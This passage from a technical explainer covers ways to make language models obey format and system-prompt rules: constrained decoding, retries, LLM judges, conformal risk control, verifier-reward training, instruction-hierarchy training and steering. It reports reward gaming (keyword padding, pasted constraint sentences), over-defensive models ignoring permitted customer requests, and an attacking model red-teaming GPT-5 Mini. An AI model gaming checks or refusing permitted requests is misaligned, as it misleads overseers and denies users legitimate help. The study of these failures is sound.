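where T is the number of tokens in the correct answer and Z₁ to Z_T are the shares of probability that the model gives to allowed tokens at each step on the way to it. No share can be more than 1, so the division can only raise the result or leave it unchanged. If the correct answer has a probability of 40%, and at one step the mask removes tokens worth 20%, the new probability is 0.40 / 0.80, or 50%.

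This requires the correct answer to satisfy the constraint. For accuracy to rise rather than stay the same, the mask must also remove at least one token that the model might have chosen at some step along the path to the correct answer.

The proof is sound, but it counts every invalid output as a wrong answer, which is appropriate only when the program receiving the output can't read invalid ones. If the program can strip away a code fence and read the JSON inside, the mask would block replies that the program could have used. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their first assumption fails in that case.

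The proof also doesn't compare masking with retrying broken replies. In the earlier example, suppose that B leads to the right answer and A to a wrong one. Masking leaves accuracy at 40%, as the proof allows, but raises the share of valid wrong answers from 6% to 60%. Without the mask, the shop's software would have detected the 54% of replies that were broken. If a developer had discarded those, 87% of the remaining replies would have been right.

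### What the experiments found

Nguyen and colleagues also tested eleven open models. Ten solved problems, including school mathematics and joining the last letters of several names, and the eleventh converted answers into JSON. With the same prompt and expected format, constrained decoding did at least as well as unconstrained decoding, and usually better.

Much of the gain came from giving the decoder information about the answer beyond its format. When Llama 3 8B reasoned freely and then gave the last letters of four names in JSON, it scored 53.6% both without a mask and with one that enforced only the JSON. Its score rose to 71.0% when the mask also required exactly four letters. In one case, a model had correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya", and the four-letter rule restored the missing "a".

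Some of the other gains were large only because the scoring was strict. Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on school mathematics with unmasked JSON and 86.7% with the mask, but almost none of the unmasked outputs were in the exact required format. As with the hand-written prompts in the AloLab experiment, a program that accepted looser formatting might have recovered many of the answers.

Other researchers have measured lower accuracy with constrained decoding. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) gave simple problems to three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters each, small enough to run on cheap hardware. Ray requested JSON in the prompt in one version, and in the other used a mask to enforce a schema with room only for the answer. With the mask, valid outputs rose from 61.5% to 100%, but correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%.

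That fall overstates the harm, because it counts right answers in JSON that a program couldn't use. The share of outputs that were both valid and right fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%. But those figures are averages, and the models differed widely. SmolLM2 gained about 16 points, while the two Qwen models lost about 6 and 13. A slightly larger Qwen model, with 3 billion parameters, lost 15.

These losses don't contradict the proof if the schema changed the models' reasoning as well as their format. Ray points out that a small model may need to write out intermediate steps, and a schema with only an answer field leaves no room for them.

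A second experiment by Ray is harder to explain. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every output was valid JSON whether or not the mask was on, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% to 48.0% with the mask on. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

If the outputs were already valid without the mask, the mask should have removed almost nothing, so something else probably changed. The engine may have enforced a field order or spacing that the schema didn't require. The prompts may also have differed. The prompt that Ray prints doesn't list the field names, and such a small model could hardly have guessed them all 200 times in a row, so the version without the mask presumably included more instructions. Whatever the cause, a developer who monitored only validity would have seen a perfect score both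 before and after turning on the feature.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* separates the effect of requesting JSON from the effect of enforcing it. Three models answered 200 school mathematics problems five times over, with their reasoning mode off. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
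| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Asking the models for JSON did little harm and helped two of them. Enforcing it with constrained decoding lowered scores by 1.2 points for Qwen, 4.4 for gpt-oss (a noisier result) and 25.3 for Llama.

On the same kind of problem, Nguyen and colleagues found that enforcing JSON raised the score of a closely related model, Llama 3 8B, from 42.1% to 71.8%. Without the mask, only 58.7% of its outputs were readable, and about 72% of those were correct. The mask therefore made nearly every output readable but barely changed the accuracy of readable outputs. If the scoring in *Inference for Reasoning Models* accepted correct numbers from badly formed JSON, a mask could have raised its scores much less. That could explain why one study found a gain and the other didn't, but not why Llama 3.1 lost 25 points. The schema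 may have cut the model's reasoning short, as in Ray's first experiment.

The tool-call tests in the same book matched the proof's predictions. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B already produced valid calls every time, and enforcing the schema did not change their accuracy. For Qwen3-8B, enforcing it raised valid calls from 84.5% to 100% and correct calls from 52.0% to 57.5%.

The clearest risk comes from constraining the reasoning itself, which the proof doesn't cover. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026), a model had to review its own answers in a fixed structure, and its accuracy dropped from 50% to 38%. The drop could still be chance, since 23 answers got worse and 11 got better (p = 0.059). Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", which generally helped but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on competition mathematics by 6.6 points.

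### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

A developer can avoid most of this risk by leaving the reasoning unconstrained and applying the mask only to the final answer. The reasoning is then fixed before the mask takes effect, which is the situation the proof describes.

One way is to have the model solve the problem in ordinary text, then use a second call, with the mask on, to copy the answer into JSON. This nearly doubles the number of tokens. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a method that needs only one call. The model writes freely until it would otherwise end its reply, and the software then turns on the mask and requires a JSON object. In their tests this added fewer than 15 tokens.

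They compared the single-call method with a JSON object that had one field for the reasoning and another for the answer. Both versions used masks that enforced the format and the type of answer:

| Task and model | Reasoning inside the JSON | Reasoning first, then JSON |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B | 63.4% | 75.8% |
| School mathematics, Llama 3 8B | 71.8% | 77.8% |
| School mathematics, Qwen3.5-9B | 91.9% | 93.9% |
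| Last letters, Qwen3-1.7B | 9.8% | 65.2% |
| Last letters, Llama 3 8B | 2.0% | 71.0% |
| Last letters, Qwen3-8B | 79.6% | 76.4% |
| Last letters, Qwen3.5-27B | 93.3% | 95.7% |

Reasoning first usually did better than reasoning inside the JSON, by a wide margin for some of the weaker models, though the largest model lost little. The mask didn't cause Llama's 2.0% score, since the model scored zero on the same JSON task without one. The format itself seems to have made the model reason badly.

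Ray found the same pattern in a small study of four models. Outputs were both valid and correct 26.8% of the time when the schema had room only for an answer, 36.5% when it also had a field for a short explanation, and 40.7% when the model solved the problem first and then filled in the schema.

If a developer keeps the reasoning inside the JSON, its field must come before the answer, because an explanation that follows the answer can't improve it. The shop's schema could have a text field called "working" followed by "minutes", but it would be safer to let the assistant work out the estimate without the mask and apply the mask only to the final object. For an ordinary reply to a customer, the mask would have to cover the whole visible text, but a model that reasons before replying could still reason without it.

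## What do checking, retrying and filtering achieve?

A mask can enforce the format of the bicycle shop's booking data, but a provider may not accept one for the owner's rules about ordinary replies. A checker in the shop's own software can still inspect each reply before the customer sees it. The software then accepts the reply, repairs it, asks the model for another or, failing that, sends a message the owner wrote in advance.

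*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) argues that such loops depend mainly on how the software observes the result. A process can't detect many of the defects it creates, so the check has to use a different process. The shop's software should therefore count the words in the text the chat window will display instead of asking the model how many it wrote.

### Repairs that need no model

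A few lines of code can fix some violations. Anthropic suggests removing a stray preamble this way, and a program can also turn exclamation marks into full stops or strip the code fence from around a JSON object. These repairs take almost no time and always remove the character or phrase they target.

Repairing a reply with software can cause other problems. If the program replaces an em dash with a comma and a space, "brakes—the" becomes "brakes, the", which a verifier that splits text at spaces counts as two words instead of one. An 80-word reply then has 81 words. Deleting bullet marks leaves a series of fragments, and cutting a reply at the 80th word usually removes the closing question. The software should run every check again after a repair, and should repair only things that carry no meaning.

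### What a retry is worth

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 90% success rate and five attempts, that is 0.1⁵, or one failure in 100,000 requests. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the number of attempts needed to bring the failure rate down to a target δ:

n = log δ / log(1 − p), rounded up

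A model that succeeds half the time would need 17 attempts to match the reliability of five attempts at a 90% success rate. Retrying adds few replies when the success rate is high, because most requests stop after the first attempt. At 90%, the average is about 1.1 replies per request.

The catch is that requests differ. Suppose 5% of them always fail, while the rest succeed 94.7% of the time, so that the overall rate on the first attempt is still 90%:

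| Attempts allowed | Failures if every request has a 90% chance | Failures if 5% of requests always fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% |

In the last column, nearly all the benefit comes from the first retry. The failure rate after n attempts is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all requests, which is never lower than the rate the simple formula gives using the average p. An owner can see this in the logs as a pass rate that falls with each retry. In this example, 90% of first attempts pass, but only 47% of second attempts and 5% of third attempts do.

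Real failures cluster like this. In *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026), eight LLM classifiers each judged the same 20 prompts 100 times. On any one prompt, one classifier's answer was almost no help in predicting another's (correlations from −0.10 to 0.15). Across prompts, the correlations reached 0.69 because the classifiers found the same prompts hard. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) assumes that fresh calls with the same prompt are independent draws, which seems reasonable. But the p in the formula must then be the success rate for that one request, and the owner usually knows only the average across requests.

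Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that a model's errors can cluster in a narrow set of inputs. They gave three models school mathematics problems, each with about 100,000 combinations of names and numbers. On one problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Taking a majority vote over more answers made errors more concentrated, because voting removes random slips and leaves the mistakes a model keeps making.

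The same problem arises in the shop when a customer wants eleven steps for bleeding a brake. Each retry starts from the same text, so the probabilities are the same and the model is likely to use bullets again. At temperature zero, a retry will mostly reproduce the failed reply. A better retry changes the task, for instance by telling the model to explain only the first two steps and offer to continue.

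Retrying let Vasileva's models handle only one or two more constraints, and it helped much less than it would have if each attempt's success were independent of the others. With five attempts at each prompt, the share of prompts with at least one fully compliant response rose by 22 to 24 percentage points at best, while independent attempts would have raised it by 51 to 54. The five responses were almost always worded differently, so the models were repeating the same failure in different words.

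Coding agents show a similar shortfall. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) reports that one agent solved 76.1% of tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three, compared with the 98.6% expected if attempts were independent. The paper attributes the gap to failed attempts that stay in the context and mislead the next one. That is plausible, but a second agent that started afresh each time also fell short, solving 33.2% on the first attempt and 49.5% within five, compared with an expected 87% or so. Hard tasks alone can evidently produce a gap this large. Deleting the failed reply before retrying costs nothing, so the shop may as well do it.

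### Asking the model to correct its reply

The software can also return the reply to the model and ask for a correction instead of starting again. Vasileva tried this without a checker, telling three models to review and revise their responses. The share of fully compliant responses rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the weakest of the three, by 3.7 for GPT-5.5 and not at all for Claude Opus 4.7.

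Vasileva's planning test found no consistent benefit over a control with the same token allowance. In the fitted curves, compliance with each of eight constraints was 64% with or without a plan. Two of the three models wrote the plan every time, so failure to write it can't explain the result.

A correction works much better when the model knows exactly what is wrong. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, asked 19 models for texts of an exact length, between 10 and 500 words, that also contained three to five required words or phrases. After each failure a program reported the current count, the target, the number of words to add or delete and anything missing. The model had up to eight revisions. These are the shares of texts that met every requirement:

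| Model | First draft | After 1 revision | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 32.4% | 96.0% | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 42.4% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% | 25.1% | 77.0% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 12.5% | 56.5% | 79.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.8% | 6.3% | 41.1% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% | 8.4% | 26.3% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.3% | 1.5% |

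For the best models, this is far more than blind retries could achieve. If each draft from GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 5.2% chance of being correct, nine drafts would include a correct one only 38% of the time, and clustering would lower that further.

The table also shows that success depends heavily on the model. Qwen3.7 Plus received equally exact reports and still failed more than half the time. Worse first drafts don't explain such gaps, which also appeared when Jiang and colleagues gave different models the same drafts to revise. Llama 3.1 8B ended with a correct text in 76% to 85% of cases, compared with 8% to 34% for three models of roughly similar size. Some models barely react to the report. One Qwen model typically left the word count unchanged when asked for anything from 10 words fewer to 20 words more.

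Failed runs tend to repeat earlier drafts. In the exact-length task, 84.8% of them contained a draft identical to an earlier one, and 55.4% ended with the same draft three times in a row. Deleting the earlier conversation made two models much more likely to write something new, but raised their final success by only 11 and 5 points. Jiang and colleagues also allowed up to 32 revisions for 144 failed runs from across the study, but only 12 succeeded. If the shop's assistant returns a rejected draft unchanged, the software should probably stop retrying and use the fixed message.

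A correction can also break a rule that the first draft obeyed. *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025) found that rewriting a whole response often did this, so its method edits only the faulty parts. If a 95-word reply is too long, for example, that might mean asking the model to shorten only the second sentence.

### Choosing the best of several

The software can also request several replies at once and pick one. If a program picks the reply, this resembles retrying, but the customer waits for only one round. The shop pays for every reply, even when the first would have passed.

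Dong and colleagues generated several responses to each prompt in their groups of ten similar prompts, and counted a group as passed if every prompt had at least one compliant response. Scores rose with the number of responses per prompt and levelled off at around 12. Qwen3-4B with three responses per prompt scored higher than Llama 3.3 70B, the best open model in their main comparison, with one. These results are close to the best that selection could achieve, because the same program chose and scored the responses.

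*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) measured the effect of a less reliable selector. Llama 3.3 70B answered questions under ten instructions and followed 66% of them. It then wrote five revised versions of each answer. The rate rose to 70% when an LLM judge chose the version and to 75% when exact verifiers chose. The judge was correct about 73% of the time, and its mistakes lost about half of the available gain.

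Elder and colleagues also found that five rewrites of a draft did better than five new answers but cost slightly more. A single rewrite aimed at the violations the judge had found was the cheapest method they tried, but its gain was smaller. Explaining each violation to the model slightly reduced that gain. Rewriting occasionally moved an answer off topic, in at most 7 of 538 cases.

### When the checker makes mistakes

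Let g be the share of good replies, t the share of good replies that the checker passes, and f the share of bad replies that it passes. The share of bad replies among those accepted is then

bad share = (1 − g)·f / (g·t + (1 − g)·f)

Suppose 90% of the assistant's replies have the right tone, and a judge passes 95% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 replies, it accepts 855 good and 20 bad, so 2.3% of accepted replies are bad, compared with 10% without the judge. The judge also rejects 45 good replies.

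Retrying can undo part of that improvement. In the earlier case, 5% of requests always produce a bad reply. A judge that passes each bad reply 20% of the time will approve at least one of five with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Over all requests, allowing up to five attempts raises the bad share among accepted replies from 2.3% to about 4.5%. One retry is safer than five because each extra attempt gives the judge another chance to wrongly approve a reply to a request that the model handles badly.

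These figures assume that the judge's errors are random. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. A judge closely related to the assistant may therefore approve more of the assistant's bad replies than its usual error rate suggests. Using a judge from another company should reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

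An exact verifier never passes a bad reply (f is zero), so the bad share is zero however poor the model is. The shop can therefore guarantee that no customer sees a reply of more than 80 words, if every reply has to pass the verifier after its last repair. The guarantee covers only the rule as the programmer wrote it. When Vasileva required code blocks, 82.4% of the responses that passed had satisfied the rule with empty ones.

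A verifier can't guarantee that the model will produce anything it can accept. For requests that fail every time, the shop needs its fixed message:

> I can't explain this one properly in a short message. Could you call the shop or bring the bike in?

The owner can check in advance that a prewritten fallback message obeys the length and format rules, so the customer always receives a compliant reply. But a customer who asked how to bleed a brake still doesn't know how. If 5% of customers get this message, the owner has a service problem even though the compliance rate is 100%.

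An LLM used to check the tone of replies will let some rude ones through, and it may reject every reply to a customer whose question has to be answered with bad news.

### Delay, expense and blandness

Retries happen one after another. If each reply takes three seconds, a customer whose request needs five attempts waits fifteen seconds, plus the time any judge takes to check the replies. The number of retries depends on a model's tendencies as well as its ability. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) allowed up to five retries when a model's output was unusable. On one group of tasks, the tiny Llama 3.2 1B needed a retry on 68.6% of calls and GPT-5.4 on none. On text and code tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed one on 10.9% of calls, though it is much more capable than Llama.

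Checking also conflicts with streaming, in which the customer sees each word as the model writes it. The software can't withdraw a sentence that the customer has already read, so it has to hold the reply until the checks finish. For some rules, it can stop the model early. If bullet lists are banned, for example, it can stop at the first line that starts with a bullet mark and avoid paying for the rest of the list.

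*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that takes this further by recording each opening that has led to a violation and removing it from later draws. The method wastes fewer attempts than ordinary retrying and, unlike masking, doesn't distort the choice between valid replies. It has to adjust the model's probabilities directly, so a shop can't use it if its provider doesn't expose them.

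Even a perfect filter changes the mix of replies that customers read. Suppose half of the assistant's drafts tell the customer to bring the bike in, and 99% of these pass, while the other half explain the repair, and 60% of these pass. After filtering, about 62% of replies will tell the customer to bring the bike in. Filters can favor short, cautious replies because these contain less that could be wrong. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies could strengthen the effect if the judge gives cautious replies higher scores. The owner should compare accepted and rejected replies from time to time, and loosen a rule if the rejected ones are more helpful.

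### Can statistics put a limit on the errors?

Conformal risk control offers a weaker guarantee for qualities that no verifier can check. It gives each output a reliability score, such as the model's own confidence, and releases only outputs that score above a threshold. The developer sets the threshold using a sample of outputs whose correctness is known, so that the average error among released outputs is below a chosen limit with, for example, 90% confidence.

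Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, examines when this is possible. If a share μ of outputs is wrong and the limit is α, even a perfect score must withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them. If 10% of the shop's replies have the wrong tone and the owner will tolerate 2%, the software has to hold back at least 8.2%. A real score confuses good and bad replies and has to hold back more.

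The required sample can also be large. In the simplest version, the observed error rate plus √(log(2/δ) / 2m) must be below the limit, where m is the number of rated outputs above the threshold and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. For a 2% limit at 90% confidence, the owner would need about 3,750 rated replies, all of them acceptable. One of the sharper bounds that Kotte tests reduces this to about 350 in the same ideal case.

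Kotte tried the method on six open models, with tasks such as answering questions, labelling names in text and extracting JSON fields. At strict limits, the best version could certify only 80 of 716 combinations of model, data, score and limit, mostly because the models were wrong too often. JSON extraction was the easiest task, with an average error of 3.3% in the values of the fields. None of the tasks involved tone or persona. To apply the method to those, the owner would need people to rate the sample, and the reliability of the guarantee would depend on how well the raters agreed.

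Instead of withholding a whole reply, some conformal methods delete doubtful statements and release the rest. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that this often leaves a response incomplete or unhelpful. For example, a repair guide with one step missing could be worse than no guide.

The guarantee also holds only while new requests resemble the sample. Kotte set the threshold on one dataset and applied it to another. In 14 of the 16 transfers where the model's error rate was above the limit, the error rate of the released outputs was above it too. A shop would have to rate a new sample if it started selling electric bikes or switched to a different language model.

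## Can training or steering a model make it follow the prompt more reliably?

Checking and retrying don't change the probabilities a model assigns to tokens, but training, guidance and steering do. A token's score is z = w·h + b, and a prompt can affect only h, the internal state the model computes from the text so far. Training changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine w, h and b. Guidance adds a correction to z during generation, and steering edits the internal activity that produces h. Nearly all of these methods require access to the weights, so a company that uses a provider's model benefits only if the provider applies them.

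### Rewarding replies that pass a verifier

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat behavior that was rewarded. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) added one or more constraints to ordinary requests and wrote a small program to check each constraint. The model answered each prompt 16 times and received a reward for every constraint an answer met. Training then made the tokens in answers with above-average rewards more likely and those in answers with below-average rewards less likely.

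This works only if some of the answers succeed, because if all 16 fail equally, the model has no better answer to learn from. Usually some do succeed. *VerIF* (2025) found that two models scored over 20% higher on IFEval when they had 64 attempts at each prompt instead of one. The models could already produce compliant answers, but not often enough. Training makes the extra attempts in advance, so they don't have to be repeated for every request.

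A model can also learn to do well on a test without getting good at following instructions. IFEval has only 25 types of constraint, and developers often train on the same types. Pyatkin and colleagues therefore built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. In 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench, while even some very small models scored above 80% on IFEval. Both models are now old, but the gap is a reason to distrust a high IFEval score.

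The table shows how the training changed Tülu 3 8B, an open model that had already had two rounds of post-training. AlpacaEval, an automatic chatbot comparison, measures general answer quality.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Reward from verifiers | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Reward from verifiers and a preference model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

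With verifiers alone, the model improved by 19 points on constraints it had not been trained on, so part of the skill carries over. It still failed more than half of IFBench.

How well the skill carries over depends on what the model was trained on. When the training prompts allowed, say, 20 to 40 sentences and the test allowed 1 to 20, the model did worse than when the ranges matched. Training on a wider range that included the test's range worked as well as training on a matching one, and often better. Leaving length constraints out of training noticeably lowered the IFEval score, while leaving out rules about format or capital letters barely affected it. A company that wants a model to respect 80-word limits should therefore train it on word limits, including some near 80. The experiments each took about a day on eight graphics processors, which is affordable for a company that runs its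 own small model.

### What the reward leaves out

The 12-point fall on AlpacaEval is a serious drawback. Scores for mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning changed by less than 3 points, so the model kept its abilities but wrote worse answers. In one example, the prompt asked what discount would maximize a flower shop's profit, and also required at least 972 words, six highlighted passages and several keywords. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold and never mentioned flowers, but a program that counts words and keywords can pass such an answer.

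Pyatkin and colleagues' remedy was to add a second model that predicts how much people would like the answer. If V is the verifier's reward and S the second model's score, the final reward is

F = V + 1 if V > 0 and S is above a threshold

F = V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S is at or below it

and F = V when the answer earned nothing from the verifier. An answer now has to meet constraints and be reasonably good to earn the full reward. This restored most of the AlpacaEval score, but only about 4.5 of the 19 points gained on IFBench survived. The combined run was fairly short, at 1,100 steps, so longer training might have kept more.

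Models can also satisfy a constraint superficially, which is harder to spot. A model told to give a story a happy ending might just append "this story has a happy ending". *UNSPECIFIC* (Sharma, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in nine existing models, which wrote news articles, stories and blog posts under 39 constraints at a time. LLM judges checked whether the full text met each constraint, and then whether a summary a quarter as long still did. A constraint built into the substance should survive summarizing, while a pasted sentence should not. In news articles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 met 85.2% of the constraints in the full text and 22.7% in the summary. GPT-5 Mini's stories did much better, with 95.1% and 69.9%.

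Much of the drop may just reflect length, because a short text has little room to meet 39 constraints. GPT-5 Mini met 41.5% of the constraints when it wrote short news articles from scratch, only slightly more than the 38.5% it met when summarizing its longer articles. Llama 3 8B met 21.3% in short articles but only 6.9% in summaries, and this larger gap is better evidence of superficial compliance.

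Sharma and colleagues suspect that training encourages models to paste constraints into their replies when developers extract those constraints from an existing text, since a model can then score well by doing so. In the bicycle shop example, this would mean beginning a reply with "Calmly speaking". They didn't train a model to test this, but the flower shop answer at least shows that reinforcement learning can produce an extreme version of the same shortcut.

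Verifiers cannot directly reward a quality such as calmness. *FMBench* (2026) lists attempts to extend verifier-based training with LLM judges, scoring guides and checklists. These cover more kinds of instruction, but the model then learns to produce whatever the judge tends to approve, including responses it approves by mistake.

### Training a model to put the system prompt first

Some failures have nothing to do with skill, because the model simply obeys a customer who contradicts the system prompt. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define what should happen as a procedure. Start with every possible reply and go through the instructions from the highest authority to the lowest. Each instruction narrows the set of acceptable replies, unless it would leave none, in which case the model ignores it:

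B(i) = B(i−1) ∩ C(i) if any reply satisfies both, and B(i−1) otherwise

Here B(i) is the set of replies still acceptable after step i, and C(i) is the set that satisfies the i-th instruction. If the shop bans lists and a customer asks for an answer in French, the assistant should write French prose. If the customer asks for a list, the assistant should disregard that request because the ban has already ruled out every list.

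Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5 Mini with this procedure. They kept the high-priority instructions simple, such as including the word "kiwi", so that a failure would reflect a wrong priority rather than a hard task. An attacking model wrote, tested and revised user messages to make GPT-5 Mini break the instruction, and a program graded the replies. Because a model could have scored well by refusing anything suspicious, some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, and refusing those counted as failure.

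The average score across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. In conflicts between a developer and a user, which is the shop's situation, it rose from 83% to 95%. When people attacked the model and adapted to its replies, its success rate rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The model also improved by 7 points on each of two tests from Mu and colleagues' 2025 work on system prompts. But it lost some appeal as a chatbot. Its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%, and a score for how much users like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. A shop would probably accept that trade, though the model still failed in about 5% of conflicts between a developer and a user.

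Training examples don't have to look like real requests. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of instructions that each treat the other as text to process. For instance, the system message says to put the user's message inside XML tags, while the user's message says to swap upper and lower case in the system message. To obey the system message, the model must tag the user's message without following it. The researchers used code to generate the right and wrong answers for 9,544 such conflicts, and training raised the probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one.

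The measure of success was

conflict resistance = performance with a conflict / performance without one

Conflict resistance, the ratio of a model's performance with conflicting instructions to its performance without them, rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma 4 12B on tests that included translation, tool use and formatting rules. Average performance without conflicts changed by less than 2 points. However, the ratio leaves out ordinary failures, so a model that obeys a rule only half the time, with or without a conflict, still scores 100%.

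A few scores went above 100% in a version that mixed these examples with older training data, meaning the model did better when someone contradicted the system prompt. Chen and colleagues call this over-defence and suggest adding examples without conflicts. A shop's over-defensive AI assistant, for example, might ignore a customer who asks for a shorter answer, even though the request doesn't conflict with the system prompt.

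*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gain: training models to reason about which instruction takes priority improved results by about 20 percentage points when instructions conflict. *HIPO* (2026) maximizes how useful replies are to the user while keeping average compliance with the system prompt above a chosen threshold. Because the threshold applies to the average, individual replies can still violate the system prompt.

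### Training a model to stay in character

Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for keeping its persona over a whole conversation. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to play a chat partner, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a patient in counselling. Without this training, models play patients poorly, because their simulated depression can disappear immediately after a few kind words from the therapist.

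After each line, a larger Llama model read the persona and the line and decided whether the two were consistent. The score for a conversation is the share of lines that passed:

C = (1/T) · Σ J(P, r(t))

where P is the persona, r(t) is the line at turn t, T is the number of lines, and J is 1 for consistent and 0 for inconsistent. The same judgement served as the reward during training. The model saw the whole conversation so far at each turn, so it could learn to stay in character late as well as early.

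Consistency rose by 58.5% for the chat partner, 37.6% for the patient and 20.6% for the student, and it stayed high in longer conversations of up to 60 turns. The paper's headline figure, a cut in inconsistency of over 55%, is a different quantity and doesn't describe every role. In an earlier test, the untrained model scored 0.62, 0.66 and 0.82 for the same three roles. If those starting points still apply, the trained model reached about 0.98, 0.90 and 0.99, and roughly one in ten of the patient's lines still clashed with the persona.

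These numbers make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the judge that provided the training reward also scored the results. Human raters also saw an improvement, but they read only ten of the new conversations. The judge's ratings of whether a line fitted its persona had matched people's ratings 75% to 90% of the time, depending on the role.

A model could also score well on this measure by rarely showing its persona, because a bland line contradicts nothing. The simulated student with ADHD who gradually stopped fidgeting might have passed every check. Similarly, the shop's gruff mechanic could avoid saying anything out of character and still end up sounding like every other assistant. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that the reward can also penalize a justified change, such as a patient who slowly starts to feel better.

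### Correcting the scores during generation

Guidance during generation leaves the model's weights alone and changes its choice of tokens. SyRuP, the method that Kim and colleagues developed for system prompts, considers the ten highest-scoring tokens at each step and picks the one with the highest value of

z(v) + 0.05·r(v) + 2·(z(v) − z₀(v))

The first term is the model's ordinary score for token v. The last term amplifies the system prompt's effect, much like the method in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*. Here z₀ is the score v would get if a neutral prompt replaced the developer's.

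In the earlier invented example, a weak ban cut a bullet's lead over an ordinary word from 2 points to 1. Because the ban moved the lead by −1, the last term adds −2, which puts the ordinary word ahead by 1. The ban now succeeds, but it would still fail if it had originally left the scores unchanged, because there would be no effect to amplify.

The middle term, r(v), comes from a small added network that estimates how well a token fits the system prompt. Kim and colleagues trained it on about 65,000 examples, each with a system prompt, a request, a better reply and a worse one. The network learned to give the better reply a higher average reward per token.

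Researchers tested SyRuP mainly on three small models. Multifaceted-Bench pairs requests with detailed system prompts, and an LLM judge scores the replies from 1 to 5. IHEval includes cases where the user contradicts the system prompt.

| Test | Model | Ordinary generation | SyRuP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multifaceted-Bench | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 3.25 | 3.95 |
| Multifaceted-Bench | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.91 | 4.32 |
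| IFEval | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.5% | 41.2% |
| IFEval | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 71.2% |
| IHEval, conflict in one turn | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12.2% | 24.2% |
| IHEval, conflict over several turns | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 25.0% |

The small Qwen model's score on multi-turn conflicts nearly quadrupled, but it still failed three quarters of them. A large model trained on instruction priority performs far better to begin with, and nobody knows how much SyRuP would improve it.

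Both corrections help. On Multifaceted-Bench, Qwen scored 3.43 with the reward alone, 3.68 with the amplification alone and 3.95 with both. The reward adds only 4% to the time per token, but the amplification doubles it because the model has to compute its scores under two prompts. The full method takes 2.18 times as long as ordinary generation. Making either correction too strong lowered the scores.

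Because SyRuP doesn't enforce a formal rule as a mask does, it can favour a calm tone as well as a format, but it can't guarantee either. It also can't help when all ten candidate tokens would break the prompt's instructions. To use it, a developer needs access to the model's internal activity and has to train a separate reward network for each model.

### Holding a model near its default persona

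Steering edits a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes before it produces its scores. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used steering to keep models close to the helpful assistant persona that post-training produces. Their study of drift used no system prompt, so it covers the default persona rather than one a developer has assigned.

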